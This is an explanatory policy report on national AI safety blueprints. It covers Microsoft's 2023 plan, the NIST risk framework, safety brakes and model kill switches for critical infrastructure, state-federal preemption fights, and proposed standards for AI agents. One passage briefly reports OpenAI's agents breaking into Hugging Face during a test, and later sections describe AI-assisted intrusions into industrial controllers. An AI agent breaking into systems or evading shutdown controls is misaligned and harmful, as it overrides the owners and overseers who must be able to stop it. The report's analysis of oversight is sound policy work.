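# A national blueprint for AI safety: government frameworks, safety brakes for critical infrastructure, and public-private partnerships

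## What is a national blueprint for AI safety?

A national blueprint for AI safety is a proposal for keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm in a country. It divides duties among the government, the companies that build AI and the organisations that use it. Companies, legislators and governments write blueprints to influence future laws, purchasing rules and technical standards, but a blueprint itself has no legal force. Readers can test one by asking who would carry out each duty, who would check, and what would happen to anyone who ignored it.

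The best-known example is Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023). Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, presented it in Washington on 25 May that year. Others have written plans since, and in 2026 debate in the United States shifted towards emergency shutdown of AI models. Microsoft's five-point list is still a convenient frame because most later disputes fall under one of its points.

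### Where the plan came from

OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger system, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the White House (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate whether the systems are safe, and how to secure them against attackers. Officials also urged the companies to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January. Microsoft made several of the promises in its blueprint in response to that meeting.

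Twelve days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee and urged the government to consider licensing or registration for AI models above a certain threshold of capability (Altman, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, 2023). He also proposed a US or global agency to do the licensing, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Microsoft endorsed the idea the following week, when Smith told his Washington audience that "AI will require a license", the technology news site GeekWire reported.

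### The five points

1. Build on government safety frameworks. Microsoft promised to apply the NIST framework to all its AI services, and it wanted an executive order obliging suppliers of certain AI systems to the federal government to declare that they follow it too. It also promised that experts from outside the product team would attack each high-risk system before release to look for faults, which engineers call red teaming.

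2. Require safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Smith's comparison is with the brakes on lifts, school buses and high-speed trains: an AI system that runs a power grid, a water system or city traffic should come with a means of disengaging it. The government would decide which systems need one and make sure that operators test them, and the AI would run only in licensed data centres, whose operators could step in if the first brake failed.

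3. Match legal duties to the layers of the technology. For applications, the products that people use, Microsoft thinks existing law mostly suffices: a bank that may not discriminate in mortgage lending may not do it with AI either. For the most capable models, and for the data centres that run them, it wants licences and a new government agency.

4. Promote transparency and access. Microsoft committed itself to an annual report on how it governs its AI, and supported a public register of high-risk systems and labels on AI-generated video and audio. "Access" here means mainly computing power for universities and nonprofits. Microsoft backed a proposed National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for academic researchers.

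5. Form public-private partnerships that use AI against the problems new technology brings. The models are the Christchurch Call, a 2019 agreement between governments and technology companies to stop terrorists livestreaming their attacks, and the help that technology companies gave Ukraine against Russian cyberattacks. This is the vaguest of the five points; its most definite item is a Microsoft tool that marks AI-generated images and video with their origin.

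Microsoft intended the plan for other countries too. Smith made the case in Brussels that June, in a chapter for a European edition, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), and versions for India and Japan followed later that year. The Indian edition of Microsoft's *Governing AI* keeps the five points and repeats the chapter on safety brakes almost word for word. The American text predicts that the Food and Drug Administration will need AI experts, and the Indian edition predicts the same for India's drug regulator. The Japanese edition ties the five points to the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort that Japan was then leading, and to a 2022 Japanese law covering fourteen infrastructure sectors. Both editions ask countries to accept one another's safety certificates for AI, as they do for airliners.

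A text that can be reused so easily across countries leaves much for each country to fill in. For example, the American chapter on safety brakes explains which officials designate critical infrastructure. The Indian chapter omits that passage and doesn't name an Indian body responsible for the task.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had also drafted a framework by September 2023. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) told their subcommittee that it was "a strong and positive step".

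### The author's stake

Microsoft builds AI and sells the data-centre services that it wants the government to license. It invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and January 2023. It built a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, for OpenAI's exclusive use, and GPT-4 ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Licences for models and data centres would therefore burden Microsoft and its partner, but they would burden smaller rivals more. GeekWire made this point on the day of the launch, noting that Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on AI governance and that few competitors could match that.

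Microsoft had anticipated part of the objection. It wrote that a licence need not go to a giant cloud company, since the operator of a power or water system might build its own AI facility and qualify. That addresses formal exclusion but does little about cost, because a town's water utility could be eligible and still find it far cheaper to rent from Azure. These concerns don't make the proposals wrong, but since licensing would benefit both public safety and Microsoft's sales, the case for it needs better support than the company's own claims.

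### Models, agents and the people responsible for them

Altman describes an AI model like ChatGPT as a very large statistical prediction machine. Given a request, it predicts a likely next word, then the word after that, until it has a response. It learns to do this through training, which adjusts the model to fit an enormous body of text or other data and produces a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In 2023, OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, and let everyone else send requests to copies that the two companies kept. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are usually called open-weight models. Microsoft called it "currently trivial" to move weights across borders, which is a problem for any plan that applies in only one country.

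Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in operations. Regulators like it because they can measure it before the finished model's capabilities are known. They mostly want to use it to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. GPT-4 was one in May 2023 but is far behind the frontier now, so a law can't just list the models it covers. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold and soon replacing it with a test of capabilities, because it expected better algorithms to produce more capable models with less compute.

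An agent is a model together with software that lets it take actions such as running programs, visiting websites and sending commands to other machines, often through many steps with no person approving each one. Engineers call that software the harness. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor interviewed for the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and the script. If one model becomes unavailable, the harness can call another, just as a show can go on with an understudy.

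The developer builds a model, and the deployer puts an AI system to use. OpenAI developed GPT-4, and a bank that uses it to help decide on loans is a deployer. One company can have both kinds of role, as Microsoft does when it builds GPT-4 into its own products and also sells other firms access to it. Blueprints distinguish between the two roles because developers and deployers know different things. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the deployer knows the setting where the system is used, such as a bank's loan book or a pumping station. Microsoft argues that often nobody can test for a system's real effects until they know its application.

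### What counts as critical infrastructure

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition dates from a 2001 statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that it is still in force and that private companies own much of the infrastructure it covers. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the government's work with these companies. CISA's official list, *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, has sixteen entries: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defence industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear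 reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater.

That is a large part of the economy, and not everything in a critical sector is itself critical. The government learned this while compiling a national database of assets, which grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then it included petting zoos and water parks. A later list, which set minimum thresholds for harms such as deaths and economic loss, had 1,404 entries in May 2021. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in remarks reported by GovCIO that the agency has recently begun to concentrate on particular systems whose failure would do the most harm. He declined to count AI itself as critical infrastructure, but thought the data centres and communications networks that support it probably qualify.

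Microsoft's blueprint similarly limits which AI systems would need safety brakes. A system that controls a power company's grid might need one, but a system that answers customers' questions would not.

### A brake on infrastructure and the shutdown of a model

A safety brake takes control of infrastructure away from an AI system and puts the infrastructure in a safe condition. A model shutdown stops or restricts the AI model itself, wherever people are using it. The press calls the mechanism for a model shutdown a "kill switch", and often uses the same term for a safety brake.

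Suppose a water utility lets an AI system set its chlorine doses, and the system begins raising them for no good reason. With a brake, an operator or an automatic monitor disconnects the system, the equipment returns to a fixed dose, and staff take over. The model keeps running for its other users. In a model shutdown, the developer cuts the model off for everyone, including the utility. If the utility has no brake and nobody ready to take over, the shutdown could itself cause an emergency. But a brake at the utility cannot stop an agent that is breaking into computers somewhere else.

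Congress has mostly been discussing how to shut down AI models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. The bill's main duty falls on developers, but a law requiring safety brakes for critical infrastructure would also have to cover operators such as water utilities.

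Commentary on such bills tends to conflate model shutdown with safety brakes. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point begins with an AI attack on national infrastructure, then objects that AI is now on every phone and laptop, so anyone shutting it down would first have to find all of it. This is a serious objection to model shutdown but a weak one to a safety brake, because a utility ought to know which system it has connected to its own pumps.

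The confusion can also make kill switches seem better proven than they are. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, writing with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point to the automatic systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. Those systems closely resemble safety brakes, because each guards a known process at a known site. Their record is weaker evidence that a model running in many data centres at once could be stopped. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) draws the same contrast with the stop buttons on factory floors.

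### Guidance, purchasing conditions and law

The duties in a blueprint also differ in how binding they would be. Voluntary guidance, such as the NIST framework, describes good practice, but organisations can ignore it without breaking any rule.

A purchasing condition puts more pressure on suppliers because the government refuses to buy from those that do not meet it. Microsoft proposed turning the NIST framework into such a condition through self-attestation, in which a supplier declares that it meets a minimum standard. The value of that declaration depends on whether anyone checks it. At first, the condition would cover only AI that federal agencies buy for decisions affecting people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It would not cover a control system that a private power company buys for its own grid.

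A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they want government contracts, and can impose penalties. The safety brakes and licences Microsoft proposed would need legislation, but years may pass before a statute takes effect. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 to make companies report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In September 2026 companies were still waiting for the final rules, according to Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*. CISA expected the rules to apply to more than 300,000 organisations, but those near the edges of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors could not be sure whether they were included. A safety-brake law that used the same list of sectors would start with the same uncertainty.

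## Which government frameworks exist, and what makes them binding?

The United States has several government frameworks for AI safety, nearly all of them voluntary. The most influential is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress requested in a 2020 law. A framework like this becomes binding only when an agency writes it into contracts, a legislature refers to it in a statute, or a regulator turns it into a rule. Since 2023, federal officials have begun several such efforts and abandoned most of them.

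### The NIST framework at a water utility

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose the water utility from the earlier example is still deciding whether to buy the AI system that would set its chlorine doses. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much makes the water unsafe to drink.

The Govern function in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* covers who is responsible and how much risk the utility will accept. The utility's managers would add the system to a list of the AI they use, name the person who may order it switched off, and agree with the supplier on what happens if the model changes or the service fails. Governance runs through the framework's other three functions, so the managers can't settle these matters just once.

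To map the risks, staff write down what the system is for, which sensors it depends on and who drinks the water. Then they list what could go wrong, such as a dirty sensor, an intruder who sends false readings, or a storm that changes the river water in ways the training data never covered. They also ask whether a simple controller would work just as well. At this point, the utility might decide not to buy the system.

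If it goes ahead, its engineers measure the risks they have mapped. They could run the AI beside the existing controller for some months, without connecting it to the pumps, and count how often its doses would have left the safe range. They could feed it faulty readings to see whether it raises an alarm or carries on. NIST also wants them to record the risks they can't measure.

Manage means acting on the results. The utility might confine the system to a narrow band of doses, or let it recommend doses that an operator approves. It would also monitor the system after launch and prepare for failures. One outcome NIST lists under this function is a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that doesn't behave as intended, with staff who know who is responsible for doing so. This is close to a safety brake, so the first point of Microsoft's blueprint already includes a voluntary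 version of the second.

NIST did not write the framework for enforcement. The framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", according to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), and organisations can take them in any order. Each organisation also decides how much risk to tolerate, so two utilities could both follow the framework even if one let the AI set doses overnight unsupervised and the other refused to buy it. This freedom makes sense in a guide for banks as well as waterworks, but an inspector could check only that a utility had set a limit on risk, because NIST provides no limit to compare it with. Version 1.0 is under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

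### Microsoft's plan to give the framework force

Microsoft proposed that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, set a condition for buying AI used in important decisions about the public. Suppliers would have to declare that they met minimum requirements for applying the NIST framework. A new NIST programme office would set those requirements, and Microsoft also proposed standard contract clauses for agencies and training for purchasing officials. Agencies would have to apply the framework to AI they built themselves, too.

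The minimum standard would determine what suppliers actually had to do, but Microsoft did not specify it. If a supplier needed only a written policy and a named person in charge, officials could check that easily, but a dangerous product could pass. A stricter standard would require NIST to decide which outcomes matter most for which products, which it had avoided doing in the framework itself. NIST would naturally do this in a "profile", its term for a version of the framework fitted to one sector or type of system. Microsoft suggested profiles, but only for the public sector's own decision systems.

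Its precedent came from cybersecurity. In 2020 the government discovered that Russian hackers had entered federal agencies' networks through SolarWinds software. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an order on software security, and NIST wrote a Secure Software Development Framework. OMB then told agencies to have their software vendors declare that they had followed NIST's guidance, and CISA created a common form and a central repository for the declarations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). OMB announced the requirement in September 2022, but the White House did not approve the form until March 2024, MeriTalk reported.

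The requirement ended on 23 January 2026, when OMB director Russell Vought withdrew it in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks, and did not account for insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form. The administration had earlier dropped a plan to write it into the main federal purchasing regulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

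### Does self-attestation only produce paperwork?

Vought's complaint applies equally to Microsoft's plan for AI. A supplier can fill in a form without improving its product, and large companies have the staff who are best at filling in forms.

Steve Lipner, executive director of SAFECode, a software security industry association that Microsoft helped to found, disagrees. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he replied that the paperwork was light, since vendors had only to state that they followed the selected practices and didn't have to submit a document describing how. His concern was that the form covered only part of NIST's software framework. He also values having a single standard, because one declaration was good for the whole government and agencies with few software experts could rely on it. If each agency now invents its own requirements, vendors will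 spend time on custom packages instead of on security.

Lipner is persuasive about the form's cost but less so about its benefit. He argues that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly have met the requirements already. If so, the form changed little for them. Any improvement had to come from weaker companies, which are also the most likely to sign without doing the work. A supplier that knowingly lies on a federal form risks prosecution only if someone discovers the lie.

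Microsoft asserts in its blueprint that federal purchasing has repeatedly improved products and industry practice, but it gives no measurements. Vought also gives no measurements to show that the forms failed, and they were in use for less than two years. The Defense Department, which has more experience, used to let contractors vouch for their own compliance with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive data. In 2019 its inspector general audited a group of these contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. The department has since started to require outside assessments for many contracts.

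The objection to self-attestation is largely right, but it is weaker against purchasing rules in general, because a government has a good deal of influence over a supplier if it refuses to buy until an outside assessor has reviewed the supplier's work. For AI, the assessor would still need a more definite standard than the current NIST framework.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the AI Action Plan

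President Biden adopted part of Microsoft's idea in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. He told OMB to set minimum practices for the AI that agencies themselves use, but he didn't require suppliers to attest to the NIST framework. He also invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report the largest training runs to the government and share the results of their safety tests.

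President Biden's executive order was more ambitious on infrastructure. It required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to work the NIST framework into safety guidelines for owners and operators, and then required White House officials to coordinate with agencies on making the guidelines mandatory, in whole or in part. DHS published the guidelines in April 2024, but they were still not mandatory when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Microsoft's attestation scheme would also have depended on an executive order, so a new president could have ended it just as quickly.

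The NIST framework remained in place because it comes from a statute. In April 2025 OMB replaced the Biden-era rules on federal agencies' use of AI but kept requirements for testing, impact assessment and human oversight in high-stakes uses. Those requirements could apply to an AI system at a federally run dam, but they don't apply to a town's waterworks.

The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from the framework, and that DHS set up a centre where infrastructure companies could share information about AI-related threats. It also proposed that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, but it put no new duty on private operators. The White House Accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

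Congress has done little to fill the gap. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual images published without the subject's consent. Members have proposed purchasing rules several times. A 2024 bill before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee would have given officials 15 months to update federal purchasing rules for AI, and a House bill led by Ted Lieu would make agencies use NIST's AI guidelines, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Other members prefer optional standards, and the first title of the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) concerns "voluntary" AI standards.

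### Can Washington override the states?

States have written most of the binding rules. They enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, by one industry count, and a Montana law on AI that controls critical infrastructure refers to the NIST framework. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry prefer a single national standard. Lawyers call a federal override of state law "preemption".

The first attempt to block state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

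Federal law can override state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, but an executive order like this one cannot do so alone, according to Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*. Trump also gave several agencies tasks to finish by 11 March 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that only the Justice Department met the deadline.

Even so, pressure has had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Colorado then agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced the Act with one based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops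 "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Utah's legislature considered a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". The bill passed a House committee without dissent but later died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

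As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general override of state AI laws. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing such a freeze. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte. Her party takes control of both houses in January, so a broad override looks less likely than it did a year ago.

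*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel on 1 December where the two sides met. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting rules and definitions cost small businesses most and might drive some services out of strict states. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposes a three-year freeze, telling the audience that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

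Schruers's case is stronger for models than for infrastructure. A developer sells the same model in fifty states, so fifty different audit rules would be wasteful, whereas a waterworks stays in one state and already answers to local regulators. The July version of the FRONTIER Act roughly follows this distinction, since it restricts duties on developers and preserves state rules for deployers. A state law requiring utilities to install safety brakes would probably still be allowed under the Act.

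### Guidance for infrastructure

Three federal efforts directly address AI in infrastructure. DHS published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* in November 2024, with advice from a board that included AI executives, infrastructure operators and civil rights leaders. The duties it sets out are all voluntary, and DHS divides them by layer, as Microsoft does. The framework asks cloud providers to vet their suppliers, control access to their data centres and watch for suspicious activity. Developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, and support independent evaluation of models that could put infrastructure at greater risk. Operators should include AI in their cybersecurity plans, tell the public when they use it to provide a service, and let developers know how it performs.

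A year later, CISA and eight other American and foreign security agencies published more practical advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), on using AI in the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. It assigns most of the work to operators, who should first ask whether an established technology would do. In the agencies' example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it sets targets, such as a 25% cut in downtime, and rules, such as keeping false alarms rare enough that operators don't tire of them.

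The agencies advise operators that adopt AI to test it away from the live plant and keep an inventory of every AI component. Data should flow out of the control network to the AI, without a standing connection back in that an attacker could use. The agencies also want a person involved wherever AI would actively control equipment, and thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. A utility that followed this advice could still buy the chlorine system, but it wouldn't let a language model alone control the dose.

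CISA also tells operators what to demand of their suppliers. Equipment vendors should disclose which AI features their products contain and where the models run, warn customers if they learn that the AI can give bad advice, and let the operator switch those features off. Cloud providers should document their security obligations for AI in detail. Operators can write these terms into their contracts, which would make them binding without any new law. A large power company might get vendors to agree, but a small town buying one control unit from a multinational will probably have to accept the standard contract. A federal requirement would therefore help most at small waterworks like that town's.

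A day after the guidance was published, WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed it to the water utilities that rely on WaterISAC for security warnings. It is unknown how many of them changed anything. The agencies note that most international technical standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial plant. An operator that wants to show its AI is safe may therefore have no suitable standard to test it against.

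NIST has started on a profile, a version of its AI framework for all the critical infrastructure sectors. Raymond Sheh and Martin Stanley of NIST describe it in their *Concept Note* (2026), dated 7 April. Operators would use the profile to work out what they need from an AI system and to pass those requirements on to developers and suppliers. The needs Sheh and Stanley list are stricter than those of most software: predictable behaviour, decisions that people can explain, and equipment that fails safely or loses function gradually while alerting its supervisors. They ask industry to send examples and point out gaps in existing advice, but give no publication date for the profile.

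This could become the most useful of the three documents, because a purchasing officer or regulator could take a minimum bar from it. But the profile, too, will be voluntary unless someone adopts it, and it may be some time before there is anything to adopt. A critic quoted by PYMNTS complained that NIST's response to AI agents has been "more RFIs, more listening sessions, more convening". (An RFI is a request for information.)

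### Standards for AI agents

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The bill would give NIST a year from enactment to write standards for organisations that use AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

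*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) sets out the aims of proposed standards for AI agents. An organisation that met them would keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its network, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them for data theft and for behaviour outside their approved limits, and be able to revoke an agent's access at any time. Revoking access resembles a safety brake, but cutting an agent off from a pump doesn't put the pump in a safe condition, and the sponsors' summary doesn't cover what should happen to physical equipment afterwards.

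The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, including water utilities with no federal contracts. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build them into how they buy and deploy agents, so the bill would again use federal purchasing to impose standards, an approach Vought had ended for software eight months earlier. Supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks and two companies in the internet-address business, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Infoblox, which sells domain name system technology, praised the bill for favouring ways of finding agents that build on that system. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

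A survey suggests how much organisations would have to change. Of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by Kiteworks, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, ITPro reported. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells data-security products, so it gains from alarming results, and its survey wasn't limited to infrastructure. Better figures on adoption are scarce, partly because organisations that follow voluntary guidance don't have to report it. The government can't easily tell which water utilities have applied the NIST framework, or whether those that have are safer.

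## How far does AI control critical infrastructure, and what can go wrong?

Most of the AI that power companies have described in public gives advice. It forecasts demand, sorts alarms or flags odd prices, and a person or an older control program still decides what the equipment does. AI already acts alone in parts of transport, such as driverless taxis. It is much harder to find out how often AI acts alone in power stations, waterworks and telephone networks, because operators rarely publish details of their control systems, partly for good security reasons.

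Infrastructure has long relied on automation. A protective relay cuts off a faulty power line in a fraction of a second without human approval, and engineers can predict what it will do from its settings. A trained model is less predictable because its behaviour comes from its training data, and its engineers may not find out how it handles a freak storm until one happens.

### From advice to control

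The water utility's chlorine system only advises if it displays a dose and an operator sets the pump by hand. It acts after approval if it changes the dose once the operator presses a button. It acts alone if it changes the dose and staff find out afterwards or never. An AI controller is a system that acts, with or without approval. A system that only advises is not a controller, so a safety brake has nothing to disconnect.

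The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load and some 1,250 generating units. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists only two current uses of AI, both advisory. One tool forecasts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large, flexible customers will draw, and the other detects unusual market prices. ERCOT also wants AI-driven automation, which it hopes will reduce manual errors and improve real-time control.

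Newer control-room tools also mostly help the operator. EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, offers aLLarMa, which picks out urgent alarms and answers questions in plain English. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) describes a similar alarm tool from a US national laboratory. It runs on site, so a control room wouldn't lose it if an outside AI company switched off its service. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy is funding more such work through its Genesis Mission, including tools that support grid operators in real time.

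An AI tool that only gives advice can still do harm. Its demand forecast may go straight into the conventional software that decides which power stations run, so an error in the forecast can change which ones run without anyone approving it. Staff can also lose the habit of working without the tool. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency". An operator who has let software sort the alarms for years may struggle when it fails, so even an advisory tool needs a fallback.

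Human approval is a limited safeguard because it depends on people having enough time and understanding the AI's reasoning. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that choice. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A grid control room could have the same problem if a storm produced hundreds of recommendations in a few minutes. ERCOT notes that power engineers hesitate to trust a model whose reasoning they can't follow. An operator who can't follow the reasoning may reject good advice or approve bad advice, so their approval adds little protection.

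Outside transport, the clearest examples of AI acting alone come from places where the owner controls the whole site. In 2018 Google began letting an AI system directly adjust the cooling in some of its data centres, within limits set by its engineers and with staff able to take over. For the power grid, IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a report from an engineering committee, lists neural networks as an emerging way to detect faults that draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay, such as when a live wire falls on dry ground. A detector wired to cut the power would probably have to act without approval, since waiting would leave the wire live.

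The evidence is worse for other sectors. Mobile networks have long used software that adjusts antennas and puts idle transmitters to sleep, but most published claims about AI in this work come from the operators and their suppliers. Pilot projects and vendors' case studies show what AI can do at one waterworks, but not how many others use it. Even for electricity, interest in AI is better documented than its use to control equipment. Jeremy Renshaw of EPRI told Utility Dive in 2025 that utility executives who had been sceptical five years earlier were now using AI in "innovative projects", but those projects may not involve operating equipment such as circuit breakers. A law requiring safety brakes would therefore first have to make operators report which AI controllers they have.

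### When a controller makes a bad decision

The best-documented accident involved a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres.

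The software acted on a wrong picture of the world, with no attacker involved and no goal of its own. An AI controller at a waterworks could do the same after a sensor fails, and the dose it chose might look reasonable given the false reading. Language models bring further problems. ERCOT cites their limited training data on power systems, their poor grasp of physical principles and the randomness in their answers, and concludes that they are not reliable enough for some critical applications. CISA advises keeping them out of safety decisions for similar reasons.

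A safety brake suits this hazard well because the utility can disconnect the AI from its pumps without anyone else's permission. The utility still has to notice the error in time, which is a reason to use an automatic monitor with its own sensor. It also needs a fallback state that is actually safe, since Cruise's taxi did its damage during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer.

Driverless taxis also show how one flaw can appear in many places at once. If fifty utilities bought the same chlorine system, the same unusual river conditions might cause errors at several of them on the same day. Each utility would need its own safety brake and staff ready to take over, and the supplier would need a quick way to warn the other utilities.

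### When people use AI to attack

Even if a utility uses no AI, attackers can run a model on their own computers and use it to break into the utility's ordinary equipment, especially the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that open valves and start pumps.

In August 2026, five American agencies warned that intruders were using AI to write programs that attack Siemens industrial controllers and disguise them as legitimate monitoring tools. The warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), lists energy, water, chemicals and food among the most targeted sectors. According to the agencies, AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time that such attacks require. They think the intruders are mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University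 likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

Less sophisticated attacks are already causing damage. Since 27 July, water utilities in at least seven states have reported attacks on a different make of controller, and some of these attacks degraded water operations, according to the FBI and EPA. The agencies don't attribute the attacks to AI, but their warning shows how many controllers are within reach of anyone who looks for them, and AI makes that search much easier.

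In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using autonomous tools designed to test companies' defences, and the attacks led to break-ins and disrupted services. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness, finding in minutes flaws that might have gone unnoticed for years. The tools run on cheap open models or on access bought from illicit resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, so the developer of a leading commercial model often couldn't stop the attackers by closing an account.

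The FBI's evidence is similar. In November it said that hackers had used one such tool since at least August against sectors including energy and telecommunications. The tool could cut the time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to under three hours, according to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*. On 5 December the bureau warned of intrusions with limited human involvement, which had targeted critical infrastructure organisations, among others, since at least October, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

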